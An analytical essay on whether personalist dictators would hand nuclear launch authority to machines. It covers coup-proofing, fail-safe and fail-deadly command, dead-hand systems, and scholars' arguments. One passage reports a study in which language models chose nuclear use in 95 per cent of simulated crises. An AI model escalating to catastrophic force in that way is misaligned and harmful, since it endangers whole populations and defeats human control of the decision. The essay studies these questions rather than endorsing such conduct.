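# Whether personalist regimes would delegate nuclear launch authority to machines

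## Launch authority, personal rule and the ways to hand over a decision

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures and equipment through which a state looks after its nuclear weapons and, if necessary, fires them. It determines who may order a launch, who can physically carry out the order, and what happens if the leader is dead or out of reach. Since the Cold War, engineers have been able to build systems that pass on a launch order, or carry one out, when the leader no longer can. Views differ on whether a dictator who rules alone would want such a system. One view is that he would refuse to share the decision with any person or machine. Another is that he would trust a machine before he trusted his generals. A third is that his choice would depend far more on how badly his state fears attack than on his style of rule.

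A personalist ruler has reason to fear both a coup and a foreign strike. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships*, a review of research on how dictators gather power, reports that scholars see the threat of a coup from inside the elite as the main check on them. Rulers respond with coup-proofing. They set up rival armed forces, purge officers and split commands so that no general controls enough troops to move against them. For nuclear weapons, the same caution means storing warheads away from missiles, keeping the launch codes in the ruler's own hands, and letting no officer hold a complete, usable weapon. An officer who had one would be dangerous even without firing it, because he could threaten to fire it or refuse an order to do so, and foreign governments would have to deal with him.

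Suppose an enemy opens a war with a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the ruler or cut him off from his forces. All his precautions against a coup now help the enemy. The warheads are stored apart from the missiles, only he had the codes, and the surviving officers cannot launch. A state in that position may own dozens of warheads and still lack a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. An enemy who realises this beforehand has more reason to strike. The obvious fix is to let some commanders launch without the ruler, but that gives them the control over nuclear weapons that he was keeping from them.

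Democracies face a mild form of this problem. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, a paper about the United States from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "paradox of vulnerability", in which a more capable military defends the country better against outsiders but is also better placed to abuse its power at home. An American president, though, does not normally worry that his generals will arrest him.

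### Always and never

Every nuclear state, whoever runs it, faces some version of the trade-off, usually called the always/never dilemma. In a 1992 article quoted in *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux, 2019), the political scientist Peter Feaver wrote that leaders want high assurance that the weapons will work whenever they order it, and the same assurance that nobody will ever use them otherwise.

*Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) gives two examples of the trade-off between "always" and "never". A leader who cares most about "always" can, before any attack comes, give lower commanders the ability to fire. They will respond faster, but an unwanted launch becomes more likely because fewer people have to agree to it. A leader who cares most about "never" can require layers of approval before the weapons are used. This slows the response and makes the arsenal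 easier to destroy or paralyse before anyone can use it.

Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand. From early on, American policymakers wanted far stricter civilian control over nuclear weapons than they required for conventional ones. A dictator also wants strict control, but he wants to hold it personally and has little interest in control by civilians as a class or by an office that will outlive him.

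Planners sort the tools for managing the dilemma into positive and negative controls. Positive controls, such as a back-up radio link to missile crews, ensure that the weapons can fire when the leader wants them to. Negative controls stop them from firing otherwise. The standard example is the permissive action link, a lock inside the warhead that will not arm it without the right code and allows only a few tries. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (nuclear command, control and communications), points out that these locks delay use but do not rule it out, because modern ones are hard but not impossible to bypass. Cheaper negative controls include a rule that no one may handle a weapon alone.

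Narang compares whole systems by what the force does when it receives no communication from the centre. A force that fails safe does not use its weapons, while one that fails deadly leaves whoever holds the weapons able to use them. His term "failing impotent" describes the same outcome as failing safe, but from the viewpoint of someone who needed the weapons to work.

Fail-safe design goes with assertive control, under which nobody can use the weapons unless the central leader acts. Apartheid South Africa, for example, kept its small arsenal disassembled in peacetime, and assembling a weapon required political, military and scientific representatives. Fail-deadly design goes with delegative control, under which the people holding the weapons can use them if the leader is dead or cut off. Troops holding American tactical nuclear weapons in Europe were close to this condition, because the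 weapons had few negative controls until permissive action links arrived in the 1960s. Narang objects that the distinction between assertive and delegative control is too static, because every state hands over the means to fire at some point and the real difference is when, but the terms still describe the two ends of a scale.

Arceneaux writes that assertive control typically comes from politicians who distrust their armed forces and do not want powerful military organisations involved in nuclear decisions. That description closely fits a ruler who fears a coup. It does not cover machines, which matter here because they seem to offer a force that stays under assertive control while the ruler lives and fails deadly once he is dead.

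### Authority and ability

Authority to launch a nuclear weapon and the ability to launch it can exist separately, though people who discuss launch arrangements often conflate them. Authority is the entitlement to decide, which comes from law or orders. Ability is physical and belongs to whoever has a complete warhead, something to deliver it with, and any codes that the two require.

The crew of a British Trident submarine carries all the information it needs to launch, as Narang notes, and could still do so if it lost all contact with London. American bomber crews on airborne alert in the early Cold War could also have dropped their weapons without anyone's permission. Being able to use the weapons did not give either crew the right to do so. Conversely, an heir who had lawfully inherited the presidency but was in a bunker with no working line to the missile fields would have full authority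 to launch and no ability to do so.

A ruler who worries about a coup needs to guard the ability to launch, since an officer who plans to overthrow him has already decided to break the law. Ability matters just as much to an enemy planning a decapitation strike, who cares far more about what the surviving crews could do than about what they would be permitted to do. Because nuclear laws govern authority rather than ability, a statute that allows only the leader to order a launch, or requires the forces to strike if he dies, is weak evidence about what would happen in a missile unit during a crisis.

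### What makes a regime personalist

A personalist regime is a dictatorship in which one person, rather than a party or the officer corps, controls appointments, policy and the security forces. The political scientist Barbara Geddes introduced the category to comparative politics in a 1999 typology that sorted dictatorships by whether a party, the military or a single ruler ultimately holds power. Later work added monarchies.

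The practical difference is who can veto the leader's decisions. In a party regime his colleagues can, and sometimes they remove him, as the Soviet party leadership did to Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. In a military regime his fellow officers can, and the Argentine junta replaced one general with another in 1981. A personalist ruler may also have a party and a general staff, but neither can constrain him. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda adopt the definition of Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, who call personalism the extent to which a dictator uses the "key levers of power" at his own discretion, with no high command or party executive able to veto him.

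The phrase "the extent to which" corrects an older approach. Geddes's original dataset gave each regime one label for its whole life. The political scientist Milan Svolik objected that the labels overlap, because each measures a different aspect of politics, and that nobody could say objectively when a party dictatorship had turned into a personal one. Many scholars now treat personalism as something any dictatorship can have to a greater or lesser degree, and which can rise or fall under the same ruler.

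There are two well-known ways of putting a number on it. Jessica Weeks took the yes-or-no questions behind Geddes's typology and scored each regime by the proportion of yes answers. The result is easy to understand, but it moves little during any one ruler's tenure, so it is a poor instrument for catching a regime in the act of changing. Geddes, Wright and Frantz instead ask eight questions about every dictatorship in every year from 1946 to 2010. Four concern civilian politics:

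- whether access to office depends on personal loyalty to the leader;
- whether he created a new support party after taking power;
- whether he controls appointments to the party's executive committee;
- whether that committee is missing or merely approves his decisions.

The other four concern armed force:

- whether he personally controls the security apparatus;
- whether he promotes officers loyal to him or from his own group, or forces others to retire;
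- whether he has created a paramilitary force, a presidential guard or a new security service loyal to himself;
- whether he imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

A statistical model then combines the eight answers into a single score between 0 and 1. Psychologists use similar models to mark tests. The model treats personalism as a hidden quantity that influences the answers. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, set out a closely related model for elected leaders. In it, the expected answer to question *j* is g(δⱼ + βⱼθ), where θ is the leader's hidden level of personalism in that year, δⱼ reflects how often leaders in general meet the criterion, and βⱼ measures how sharply the question separates more personalist leaders from less personalist ones. For a yes-or-no question, the function g converts the result to a value between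 0 and 1. The model estimates θ from the observed answers. Questions that separate leaders more sharply therefore count for more, whereas Weeks's index counts every yes equally.

None of the eight questions behind these scores is about warheads or launch codes. The scores also count loyalty promotions, private guards and purges, which are coup-proofing measures, so the finding that personalist rulers coup-proof their armies is partly circular. Nor does a high score show that a ruler is especially frightened. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda argue that personalism emerges when the elite's threat to remove the leader has lost its force, so the highest scorers may have the least to fear from their colleagues at that moment. The scores do support an expectation about how such a ruler treats officers. In the same data, new dictators take personal control of the military side of the regime faster than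 of the civilian side.

The 1946–2010 series ends too early to show which of the nine nuclear states are personalist today. Kim Jong Un took over North Korea at the end of 2011, and Xi Jinping became leader of the Chinese party in 2012. Classifying current regimes therefore depends on specialists' judgement. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, call North Korea's leader a personalist dictator and describe Pakistan as a de facto praetorian regime, meaning that the army holds the real power there. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda list Vladimir Putin with Muammar Gaddafi and Idi Amin among rulers who amassed personal power. Frantz and her co-authors present China as a formerly collegial regime that has moved towards personalism under Xi. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, a journalist's account of the research, lists Russia, China and North Korea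 as personalist but adds that China is still formally a party dictatorship. The personalist label is safest for North Korea and most doubtful for China, and it is not backed by a current score for any of the three countries.

### What a ruler can hand over

A ruler who wants retaliation to remain possible without him can give several things away, to several possible recipients. The table ranges from arrangements that rely entirely on people to one that needs nobody at the moment of firing. It includes the ordinary case, in which a commander acts on an order, because the others depart from it.

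| Arrangement | What passes, and when | Who or what makes the last judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Devolution to a successor | Full launch authority, when the ruler dies or cannot act | The successor |
| A commander acting on an order | The means to fire, once the ruler has decided | The ruler |
| Pre-delegation to a commander | Permission and means, before any attack | The commander |
| Automated order transmission | The ruler's own order, which a machine sends out | The ruler, when he gives or records the order |
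| Automated transfer of authority | Authority and means, when a machine finds its conditions met | The people on duty |
| Automated launch | Nothing passes to any person | The machine, applying rules that people set earlier |

Devolution here means that launch authority passes down a fixed line of political succession. The American line runs from the vice president to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet. Feaver and Geers doubt that it would work in a nuclear war, which could kill many of these people at once, while the survivors, few of whom know the war plans, would take charge too late. They reserve the word "devolution" for a separate military line, from the secretary of defense down through the senior officers, and warn that it could produce "multiple presidents" if communications failed and were then restored. In a personalist regime,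 the problem begins in peacetime, because naming an official heir singles out a challenger. Anne Meng, whose work Escribà-Folch and Timoneda quote, argues that institutions that do this help the elite coordinate against the leader.

When a commander acts on an order, the ruler makes the decision and others carry it out. Even a dictator unwilling to share power has to accept this, because he needs other people to operate the missiles. The crew can still refuse or fail, so a launch depends on human action after the ruler has decided.

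Pre-delegation is permission given in advance to named commanders to launch under stated conditions. The best-documented case is American. Instructions under an authorisation President Eisenhower gave in May 1957 allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a specific decision by the president or whoever was acting in his place. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders held authority of this kind. Feaver and Geers see several merits in pre-delegation. It defeats a decapitation strike, and it keeps legal authority with the president, who can take command back once communications return. It also costs almost nothing compared with a communications network that could survive every conceivable attack, which would matter to a poor state.

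Instructions written in advance leave the commander to decide whether the conditions hold. General Curtis LeMay, who headed the American bomber force, believed he had authority in practice to act if Washington was destroyed. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviet Union massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, which seems to mean he would have started the war on his own reading of the evidence. Such instructions can also be crude. A plan called Furtherance provided, in certain circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that the response could be aimed at one country or the other.

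Pre-delegation has to work when every link to the leader is broken, so the commander must already have everything a legitimate launch order requires, including any codes. Feaver and Geers say this means he must be able to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. They consider the risk tolerable provided that commanders act with complete integrity. A dictator who promotes for loyalty because he doubts his officers' integrity can hardly rely on that condition.

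Automated order transmission gives a machine much less to do. The ruler decides, and the machine carries his order to the launch crews, perhaps through a back-up transmitter if normal channels are gone. If he records the order in advance for release after his death, he has still decided whether to retaliate, but without knowing what the attack will look like. The machine must then also establish that he is dead, which brings the arrangement close to a transfer of authority. The crews still receive an order to fire, however, whereas a transfer would give them the power to decide.

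Under automated transfer of authority, duty officers cannot authorize a launch in ordinary times. A machine checks whether the leader is gone and, if its conditions are met, gives them launch authority and any codes they need. The officers then decide whether to launch. The usual example is Perimeter, the Soviet system that Western writers often call Dead Hand. According to most published accounts, its last step was human. "Dead hand" is also a loose term for any system meant to secure retaliation after the leadership is destroyed, whether its last step is human or automatic.

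In an automated launch system, the machine checks its conditions and fires if they are met, without a human decision at that moment. The ruler approved those conditions earlier and engineers built them in, but nobody remains who could look at a strange reading and wait ten minutes. This matters a great deal if sensors err. In the volume that Narang and Sagan edited, Christopher Clary observes that the limited accounts of American and Soviet early-warning systems suggest a high rate of false alarms.

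None of the three automated arrangements needs machine learning. A machine can detect that the leader is gone in roughly the way a thermostat detects that a room is cold, by checking readings against a fixed rule. Order transmission takes a recording, a transmitter and a switch. A transfer of authority takes a list of conditions. A hypothetical system might unlock the duty crew's safe if no coded signal has come from the ruler for six hours, instruments have registered nuclear explosions on national territory, and the headquarters does not answer. Automated launch could use the same list, with the output connected to the missiles. Cold War electronics could apply fixed rules of this kind. Software that learns from data might read the sensors better, but it would make the system's behaviour harder to predict, and a ruler considering whether to trust a machine with this decision presumably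 wants to know in advance what it will do.

Official statements about artificial intelligence may not cover other kinds of automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, separates the exercise of authority over nuclear forces from the communications, equipment and procedures that carry it out. He found no evidence, as of September 2025, that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into either. But a state with no AI anywhere near its nuclear forces could still have a dead hand made of relays, timers and seismometers, with either a human or an automatic last step.

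## The case that a ruler who fears coups keeps the decision to himself

Predictions about how a new nuclear state will control its weapons usually start from Peter Feaver's 1992 article, *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*. Reliable data on such states were scarce, so Feaver derived two propositions from general principles. Arceneaux (2015) quotes both and tests them on India and Pakistan in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*.

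Feaver expects delegative control where relations between a country's political leaders and its armed forces are stable, and assertive control where they are volatile. Relations are stable, in his sense, when the military is strong and fairly independent but has kept out of politics. They are volatile in countries with a history of coups, or where leaders have used "extraordinary control measures" that politicise the forces. A dictator who promotes for loyalty and keeps a private guard therefore belongs in the volatile group even if nobody has yet tried to overthrow him. Feaver reasons that a state adds nuclear weapons to an existing power structure, so a ruler and generals who were competing for control of the tanks will compete for the warheads as well.

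Feaver's other proposition is that he expects control to be more delegative when time-urgency is greater, because assertive control slows the response. Time-urgency is the degree to which leaders need the arsenal ready for immediate use. It rises when they think war is likely or when an enemy could easily destroy the weapons or the command system, and it also depends on what the arsenal is for.

The two propositions conflict when a dictator fears his generals and also faces a stronger enemy. Feaver's framework has no rule for choosing between them. Narang pointed out this gap, and Arceneaux later tried to fill it with his own theory. On the view set out here, the dictator's fear of his generals outweighs the threat from the enemy.

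The South Asian evidence seems to contradict Feaver's prediction. India has had no coup attempt since independence in 1947, which by Feaver's logic should make its leaders willing to delegate, yet civilians there keep physical custody of the warheads. Pakistan has had several successful coups, and its officers appear able to assemble and release weapons whether or not they have the authority. Time-urgency doesn't explain the difference either. The two countries share a border and each has a stronger rival (for India it is China), but they control their weapons in opposite ways. Arceneaux concludes that relations between soldiers and politicians matter a great deal, but in the opposite direction from what Feaver predicted.

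The evidence from India and Pakistan weakens Feaver's proposition as a general law more than it weakens the claim about personalist rulers. In Pakistan the army ran the nuclear programme, so a civilian leader who distrusted the army could do little about it. Distrust leads to assertive control only where the distrustful side is strong enough to impose it. A personalist ruler normally is, because he controls appointments and the security forces. India may even be a case of distrust leading to assertive control, since civilian fears of the army grew after the 1962 defeat by China and the military takeover in Pakistan. But these are only two countries, and neither is a standard example of a personalist regime.

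### Why coups come first

The better evidence comes from research on conventional armies. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) studied how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from coups. Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, plotters in Arab states attempted fifty-five coups, half of which succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power there, and Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979. Both were still in office when Quinlivan wrote.

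Quinlivan found five elements common to the three countries. The rulers filled critical posts with relatives and members of trusted groups. They built a second army alongside the regular one and set several security services to watch the soldiers and one another. They gave regular officers technical training and found the money to pay for all this. He writes that Iraq and Syria accepted serious limits on their military power as a result. Their leaders deliberately kept large armies from fighting as well as they could.

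Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, describes how a ruler who fears a coup controls his army. He passes over officers who have shown that they can win battles, because other officers and the troops might follow them in a coup. He restricts exercises and live firing, which give units practice but also an excuse to move weapons close to the capital. He requires even tactical decisions to go up to headquarters. He also keeps officers from sharing information freely, because they could plan a revolt in the same conversations they use to pass on battlefield news.

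Talmadge argues that rulers accept the drawbacks because a coup is over quickly, and a ruler who underestimates the danger will "rarely get the chance for a do-over." Insurgencies and street protests usually leave months or years to respond, and even a foreign invasion tends to leave some time to adapt. Personalist regimes are among the most exposed to coups because a rival can take over by arresting or killing only one man, and perhaps his immediate circle.

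Talmadge and Quinlivan disagree about whether rulers who fear coups encourage military expertise. Quinlivan thinks they do, because a skilled officer understands how much force a coup would need and will make elaborate plans that the security services can discover. Talmadge thinks they suppress it, because skilled officers are more dangerous. A nuclear ruler cannot suppress expertise entirely, since somebody has to maintain the warheads and fuel the missiles, but he can make sure that no single group knows how to do everything.

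*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that sophisticated coup-proofing helps rulers stay in office longer, but the underlying risk of a coup stays high. So even a dictator in his twentieth year in power has good reason to keep warheads away from his generals.

None of this research tested nuclear forces. Talmadge presents her main comparison, between North and South Vietnam, as a check on whether her theory is plausible. Applying these findings to nuclear weapons is an inference, though not a large one. If a ruler will not trust his generals with a well-trained armoured division near the capital, it is hard to see why he would trust them with a missile that could destroy the capital.

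### From tanks to warheads

A dictator with thirty warheads could apply the same methods to them, starting with custody. His personal guard would hold the warheads in a few depots, the army's missile troops would keep the missiles, a separate unit would run the transport between them, and he would keep the codes himself. Such a system is workable, since India runs its arsenal on roughly these lines. Arceneaux describes how civilian agencies there hold the nuclear components while the military holds the delivery vehicles. Enabling a warhead requires entering two codes at the same time. The military's nuclear command is not allowed to deal with the weapons scientists without approval from the civilian-led authority above it. India's politicians adopted the arrangement to keep civilians in charge, but a dictator could use it equally well to stop his generals from working together against him.

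Next he chooses who will guard the depots. In Quinlivan's account, a parallel army should answer to the ruler through a channel outside the defence ministry and be strong enough to fight regular troops near the centre of power. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam formed the Special Republican Guard to protect the regime's core from other forces, including the ordinary Republican Guard. According to Quinlivan, the unit was reportedly heavily involved in hiding forbidden weapons from United Nations inspectors. Although hiding weapons is a different job from firing them, this suggests that Saddam trusted the unit with his most sensitive possessions.

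A ruler who fears coups also has to watch the guards. Iraq learned the danger of relying on one security service in June 1973, when the Baath Party's security chief, Nazim Kzar, came close to seizing power. Kzar was badly organised and had little political support, but he was the regime's only security chief. Iraq added more services afterwards. A nuclear ruler who drew the same lesson would have separate services watch the warheads and the missile troops, and would let each report directly to him.

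Rulers who fear coups also purge and rotate commanders, as Kim Jong Un does by frequently replacing senior generals. Commanders who move often have less time to form bonds with their units. The ruler can also prevent any crew from rehearsing a complete launch with the people who would bring it a warhead. Saudi Arabia similarly restricts fuel for its air force's training flights, which limits how far pilots can fly.

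The protection comes from the number of separate groups that a plotter would need. Suppose that four groups have to cooperate before anyone can fire a nuclear missile, and that a plotter has an 80 per cent chance of recruiting each one without detection. If the chances are independent, his chance of recruiting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With eight groups, it falls to 17 per cent. Quinlivan similarly argues that a coup that needs more units also needs more communication between conspirators, so the security services are more likely to uncover it.

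Now suppose that a foreign strike kills the ruler and the same four groups have to retaliate without him. If each has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and doing its part, the chance that all of them do so is again 41 per cent, or 17 per cent with eight groups. These numbers are invented, and the real chances would not be independent. Retaliation might well be less likely, because the ruler has spent years teaching these groups not to cooperate. If nobody else had the codes, the chance could be zero. He accepts this risk because he fears a coup, which is also why he accepts a weaker army.

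Whether one man can keep such close control depends partly on the size of the arsenal. Jordan Seng argued in a 1997 article, *Less is More*, that minor nuclear states have advantages in command and control. Arceneaux places him among the proliferation optimists, who think new nuclear states have strong incentives to keep their weapons secure. Feaver, whose *Neooptimists and the enduring problem of nuclear proliferation* (1997) appeared in the same issue of *Security Studies*, is one of the pessimists, who stress that failures of command and control could lead to nuclear use.

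In peacetime, a small arsenal makes personal control easier. A ruler with three depots can choose every depot commander and telephone each of them himself. Asad apparently governed Syria in much this way. Quinlivan cites an account that Asad dealt with subordinates mainly by telephoning them, and that perhaps three or four security chiefs had the right to call him. No one could control thousands of warheads on submarines, bombers and missiles like that. But an enemy could prevent a small arsenal from being used in retaliation by hitting the three depots or killing the ruler. The optimists' case is therefore stronger on unauthorised use than on retaliation, and a ruler afraid of a coup worries most about unauthorised use.

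### Why a machine would not be an exception

A ruler who gives an officer launch authority takes two risks. The officer might turn the weapons against him, or might fire them when the ruler would have chosen not to. A machine has no ambitions and cannot join a conspiracy, but even a perfectly loyal one would remove only the first risk.

Personal rule consists largely of being able to decide each case as it comes. In a nuclear crisis, that freedom lets a ruler wait if he suspects a false alarm, offer terms, stop after a single exchange, or surrender in return for his life. He could lose these options if he automated launch.

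Suppose the machine is set to launch when the ruler is out of contact, nuclear weapons have exploded on national territory and headquarters does not respond. The ruler is alive in a secondary bunker with a broken transmitter. A foreign intermediary has reached him on foot with an offer of exile if he does not launch, and he wants to accept. But all three conditions hold, so the machine launches the missiles, and the enemy's retaliation kills him. A general in charge of the same missiles could have waited another hour or sent someone to look for him.

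The loss matters more because dictators often survive defeat. Saddam and Asad both remained in power after losing wars, and Quinlivan calls the politics they created "surprisingly resilient in the face of defeat." Such a ruler can hope to keep power after losing a war, but he has far less hope of surviving a nuclear exchange. A system that might start one by mistake therefore threatens the hold on power he has worked hardest to protect.

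Seng was writing about people, but his work also bears on machines. He described a tension between fixing procedures in advance and leaving commanders room to respond to events, and he noted that crises are unpredictable. Arceneaux treats extensive fixed procedures as a sign of assertive control, because they restrict what officers can do. By that measure, automated launch would be extremely assertive, since it takes fixed procedure to its limit. Yet the same procedures would also constrain the ruler, because the weapons could fire without his action at the time, which assertive control is supposed to prevent.

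The objection applies to some kinds of automation more than others. If the ruler gives the order himself during the crisis, automating its transmission leaves the decision with him, and more reliable transmission would strengthen his position. He loses that advantage if he records the order in advance.

Transferring authority automatically creates a different problem, which events in Syria help explain. In late 1983 Asad fell ill and recovered slowly. His brother Rifaat commanded four brigades, the largest force in Damascus, and Asad came to suspect that he meant to take over. In February 1984 troops loyal to the president deployed in the capital, and at the end of March Rifaat ordered his own men in. The confrontation ended only when the brothers met face to face and Rifaat backed down.

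Syria had no nuclear weapons, but if it had, and a machine had been set to pass launch authority to duty officers whenever the president could not act, those officers would have been very valuable to Rifaat, and he would have had a reason to cut his brother's communications. Plotters try to isolate a ruler anyway, and under such a system doing so might also help them unlock the weapons. Requiring a further condition, such as evidence of nuclear explosions, would make the system much harder to exploit, but the ruler would then depend on the sensors and the people who maintained them.

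AI Frontiers' commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) extends the argument to every kind of government, predicting that no state is likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future. It appeared after a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, and it argues that leaders would never put a model in a position to do so.

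Some of the reasons against delegating the decision to AI are technical. The system would have to withstand an enemy who deliberately fed it false data, and building one that can has proved very difficult. There is also no data from real nuclear wars to train it on. Nuclear forces also have little need for the speed that makes AI attractive elsewhere in the military, because their targets are usually large and planners choose them beforehand.

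The American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have authority to initiate a launch. But laws can change, and the commentary relies more on the character of politicians, who rarely lack confidence in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are "even less inclined" to do so. The example given is China, where only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

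Several of these points are weaker when applied to a dictator with a simple dead hand. A device that applies fixed rules needs no training data, although an enemy could still try to deceive its sensors. Domestic law hardly constrains a ruler who can rewrite it. The Chinese example concerns formal authority, and a secret project would not necessarily appear in published requests for proposals. The claim about character remains, but AI Frontiers offers little evidence for it beyond China. It is convincing for a living leader who would otherwise make the choice himself, but less so for one who expects to be dead, since he would be giving up a decision he could no longer make.

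### The hour before an attack

Talmadge argues only that, in peacetime, rulers put coups ahead of foreign wars, because coups are fast and final while wars usually leave time to adapt. A decapitation strike is also fast and final, since missiles could kill the ruler more quickly than his guards could and leave him no chance to correct his defences. When he believes such a strike is coming, the reasoning that made him keep control of the weapons gives him an equally good reason to make sure that someone or something can fire them.

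Dictators have relaxed their control under foreign pressure. Talmadge uses the Soviet army of 1937 to 1941 as one example of a force organised to prevent coups. Later in the Second World War, when Nazi Germany had become the greatest threat to his rule, Stalin pushed for practices better suited to fighting.

Saddam also changed course during the Iran-Iraq War. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, argues that the Iraqi army improved late in the war because he came to see the threats he faced differently and changed his policies on promotions, training, command and information. Quinlivan writes that at a meeting in March 1987, Saddam and his commanders reportedly considered that their defensive strategy might lose the war. They decided to expand the Republican Guard, which grew from about seven brigades to twenty-eight. The Guard had to recruit well beyond Saddam's home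 town of Tikrit, and it took many competent officers from elsewhere in the army.

These cases show that rulers sometimes give up control despite fearing a coup, but they do not show a ruler giving up all of it. Even during the 1991 war over Kuwait, a division of the Republican Guard appears to have stayed in or near Baghdad. Saddam also took years to make his changes. The war with Iran began in September 1980, more than six years before the meeting. A ruler who expects missiles within the hour cannot, in that time, train new crews or win the trust of generals he has spent a decade dividing.

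A ruler who fears coups may not want to delegate launch authority to his generals. A foreign attack gives them a new reason to remove him, because they might be able to make peace by handing him over. Their interests and his may differ most when the enemy's quarrel is with him personally.

Still, a ruler who means to retaliate has to hand over the means to fire at some point, as Narang says of every nuclear state. With split custody, that would mean moving the warheads to the missiles in full view of enemy satellites and sending out the codes, perhaps too late. The view that he keeps the decision to himself therefore accounts well for an arsenal locked up in peacetime, but much less well for what he might prepare in case he is about to be killed. He could keep the warheads apart from the missiles for years and still have engineers build a launch system that stays off until he activates it.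 Fear of a coup gives him a strong reason to leave that system off on ordinary days, but it also gives him a reason to rely on the system rather than a general when he expects to die.

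## The case that such a ruler would trust a machine before his generals

If the ruler decides that someone must be able to fire if an enemy kills him, he might pick his most reliable general. That general would then have codes, a trained crew and complete missiles every day, including the thousands of days when no enemy attacks.

A general who has been given control of nuclear weapons might refuse to use them after a decapitation strike. The ruler who gave him his instructions would be dead and could no longer reward or punish him. The enemy might be offering to spare any officer who held back, and the general's family could be living within range of the next strike. A ruler who foresees this cannot count on the retaliation he gave up so much control to secure.

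In peacetime, the general who controls the missiles can bargain with the ruler. He can ask for money, a promotion for his son-in-law or a say in the succession, and he is very hard to dismiss. If the ruler refuses, the general can defect to a rival faction or a foreign power and take the missiles with him. He may not even need to make threats to gain political influence, because other officers who are thinking about life after the ruler will want him on their side.

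Unlike a general, a machine has no career, relatives or home province, and plotters cannot win it over by offering it the presidency. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that a leader who might use autonomous weapons against his own people need not worry that the weapons will stop supporting his policy or ask for a raise. By the same reasoning, a ruler could entrust nuclear retaliation to a machine without empowering a potential rival.

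A personalist ruler can also switch a machine off once a crisis has passed, but he can take the launch codes back from a general only if the general cooperates or can be overpowered.

### Where the claim comes from

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green state the idea most clearly in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on how autonomous systems could affect the risk of nuclear war. They suggest that a government might turn to automation to keep its nuclear weapons in the hands of "a small number of trusted agents". They add that this could appeal most to rulers worried about a coup or other meddling by their top officers.

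Horowitz and colleagues make this suggestion about coups in two sentences of their introduction, in a passage on nuclear-armed vehicles without crews, and never develop it. When they discuss such vehicles at length, the benefits they list are military. For example, pilots of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of at most 40 hours, while uninhabited aircraft have made 80-hour flights, so a nuclear-armed drone could wait near its targets for much longer. Their general theory of which states will take risks with automation also concerns foreign threats. They expect the most risk-taking from states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. Sullivan, in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a report on Horowitz's seminar of the same title, likewise cites a leader's doubts about his second-strike capability and does not mention coups.

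It still makes sense that the idea came up in connection with crewless vehicles, because a submarine captain with nuclear missiles is out of the ruler's sight for weeks at a time, and a submarine without a crew has no captain to defect. Horowitz and colleagues see crewless vehicles mainly as a danger, because nobody on board has physical control of the weapons and an enemy might hack the controls. They note that an American stealth drone crashed in Iran in 2011 and left sensitive technology in Iranian hands. A ruler who fears his own captains might welcome a crewless vehicle, but he would lose a warhead if it crashed in hostile territory.

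Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the ruler would still need trusted agents, but that automation would let him manage with fewer and choose each one himself. How few he would need depends partly on the technicians who build and maintain the system. Horowitz and colleagues generally use "automation" to mean systems that follow if-then rules written by people, not modern AI. They consider machine learning too easy to fool for nuclear operations.

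### Johnson on authoritarian states

In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, Johnson makes the broader claim, in very similar words, that an authoritarian nuclear state that fears a coup or foreign interference may automate its forces so that only a small circle of trusted officials takes part. His examples are China, North Korea and Pakistan. He thinks such states would also worry less about the ethical and human costs of automation, especially if they doubted that their arsenals could survive an attack. Democracies, he argues, should be more reluctant because they have accountable leaders, settled relations between soldiers and politicians, and allies who share their values.

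Johnson says most about China, which keeps its warheads separate from its missiles. He finds no evidence that Beijing has given anyone lower in the chain of command permission to launch if a first strike kills the leadership. He reasons that such a government might increasingly favor automation as a way to keep control central and supervise the weapons strictly. He also points to facial recognition and social-credit scoring as signs that Beijing already uses AI to protect itself from threats at home. But he says open sources contain no unambiguous evidence that China uses AI in its nuclear command system or plans to do so soon.

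He therefore reports a motive in China, but no sign yet that anyone has acted on it. A leadership that refused to delegate to anyone, machines included, would also keep strict central control, so the Chinese facts fit the opposite view equally well. Beijing's surveillance cameras show that it is willing to use AI against its citizens, but a mistaken identification does its leaders very little harm, while a mistake in a nuclear launch system could kill them.

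Johnson's category, authoritarian states, is also too broad, since it includes many that no single person dominates. In Pakistan the army holds the real power, so the generals would decide whether to automate, and they have no reason to build a machine that protects a ruler from them. China is a doubtful case of personalism. Of his three examples, only North Korea is clearly a personalist regime.

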